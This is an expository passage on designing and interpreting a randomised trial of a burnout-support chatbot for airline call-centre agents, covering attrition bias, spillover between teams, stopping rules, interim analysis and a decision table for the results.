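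Sometimes only the keen users answer the last survey. To check for this, the airline can compare the first survey scores of agents who answered the last survey with those of agents who didn't, separately in each group. If the agents on the chatbot teams who stopped answering were unusually exhausted at the start, those teams' final average will look too good. Linos and colleagues found that the people who answered resembled the rest in characteristics such as sex, race and length of service, which is reassuring but doesn't show that they were equally burned out.

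Comparing users with non-users is worse. Before the university's wellness programme began, the employees who later took part already had medical costs $1,384 a year lower than those who didn't. Anyone who compared the two groups afterwards could have concluded that the programme saved money, but the randomised comparison found no significant saving.

The airline should therefore count every agent in the group it assigned her to, including agents who leave and those who never open the chatbot. Linos, Ruffini and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Burnout & Resignations Among 911 Dispatchers*, report that the emails cut resignations by more than half. That figure covers only people still employed when the six weeks of emails ended. More people in the email group had resigned during those weeks, though not significantly more. When the researchers included those early resignations, the overall difference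 between the groups was no longer significant.

Changes in workload during the trial can bias the comparison if they affect some teams more than others. A storm that cancels flights affects every team, so it does little to bias the results. But when agents in the chatbot and break teams leave the phones for ten minutes, their calls may go to the third group, the teams that carry on as before. Agents in the third group then get more tired, which makes both the chatbot and the break look better than they are. This would appear in call records as a rise in the third group's calls per hour from the day the trial starts. The airline can prevent it by scheduling extra staff to cover the breaks.

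If the chatbot teams are ahead of the break teams in the end-of-shift ratings in the second week but level with them by the tenth, the early benefit probably came from novelty. The breakup chatbot's advantage was smaller after a month than after a week. But the emergency call handlers' results improved over time, so a poor start wouldn't be a good reason for the airline to give up.

Agents may also say that they are fine because they think their supervisor will see their answers. Scores would then cluster at the healthy end of the scale while resignations stayed high. To check for this directly, a university can send the survey to a random half of the agents and the airline can send it to the rest. If the airline's group gives more cheerful answers, agents don't trust the airline. The answers can't be fully anonymous, because someone has to match each agent's first survey with her last, but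 an outside researcher can hold the list that links names to codes.

### When to stop the trial

Whatever the average results, the airline should switch the chatbot off at once if a manager gains access to a conversation or learns who uses it, if it encourages someone to harm herself, or if nobody receives an urgent alert. It should stay off until someone has fixed the cause. A named clinician outside the company should make the decision, since the vendor and the manager who proposed the chatbot both have reasons to keep it running.

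Detecting slower harm requires a survey halfway through the trial. An independent statistician could compare the groups at three months and recommend a pause if agents in the chatbot teams scored at least 2.4 points worse on the Copenhagen scale than those in the break teams. If enough people answer, a harmless chatbot would fail this test by chance in about one in 20 trials. This risk of a false alarm is reasonable because the test could catch a harmful chatbot early.

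The airline should not stop the trial early because the chatbot seems to be working. Repeated testing makes a false positive more likely: if the airline tests the results five times at the 5% level, a chatbot with no effect has about a 14% chance of being declared a success. Agents who want the chatbot sooner will have to wait, which is easier to justify if they can use other support in the meantime.

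### Decide what to do with the result

If the trial goes to plan, the margin of error will be about 0.14 standard deviations either way. Suppose agents with the chatbot end up 0.05 standard deviations less exhausted than those with the break. The true effect then plausibly lies between −0.09 and 0.19, and the airline can conclude that the chatbot doesn't have the benefit it was looking for. A difference of 0.10 would be inconclusive, because the range of −0.04 to 0.24 includes both no benefit and a worthwhile one. The airline should agree in advance what it will do in that case, and the sensible default is not to buy, since the vendor is the one asking for money.

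| Result after six months | Decision |
|---|---|
| Less exhaustion with the chatbot than with the break | Offer the chatbot, and keep the ten minutes |
| The chatbot and the break do about equally well, and both beat usual practice | Keep the break and don't buy the software |
| No group does better than usual practice | Go back to what is causing the strain |
| Less exhaustion with the chatbot, but less contact with colleagues | Restore that contact and measure again before extending the chatbot |
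| More exhaustion with the chatbot | Withdraw it and tell staff why |

The trial's result applies only to the version of the tool that agents used. Vendors often replace the underlying model, and a new one may be warmer, blunter or worse at noticing a crisis. Repeating the whole trial for every update would be impractical, but the airline can give the new version to a random half of its teams first and compare the two groups' end-of-shift ratings over a few weeks.
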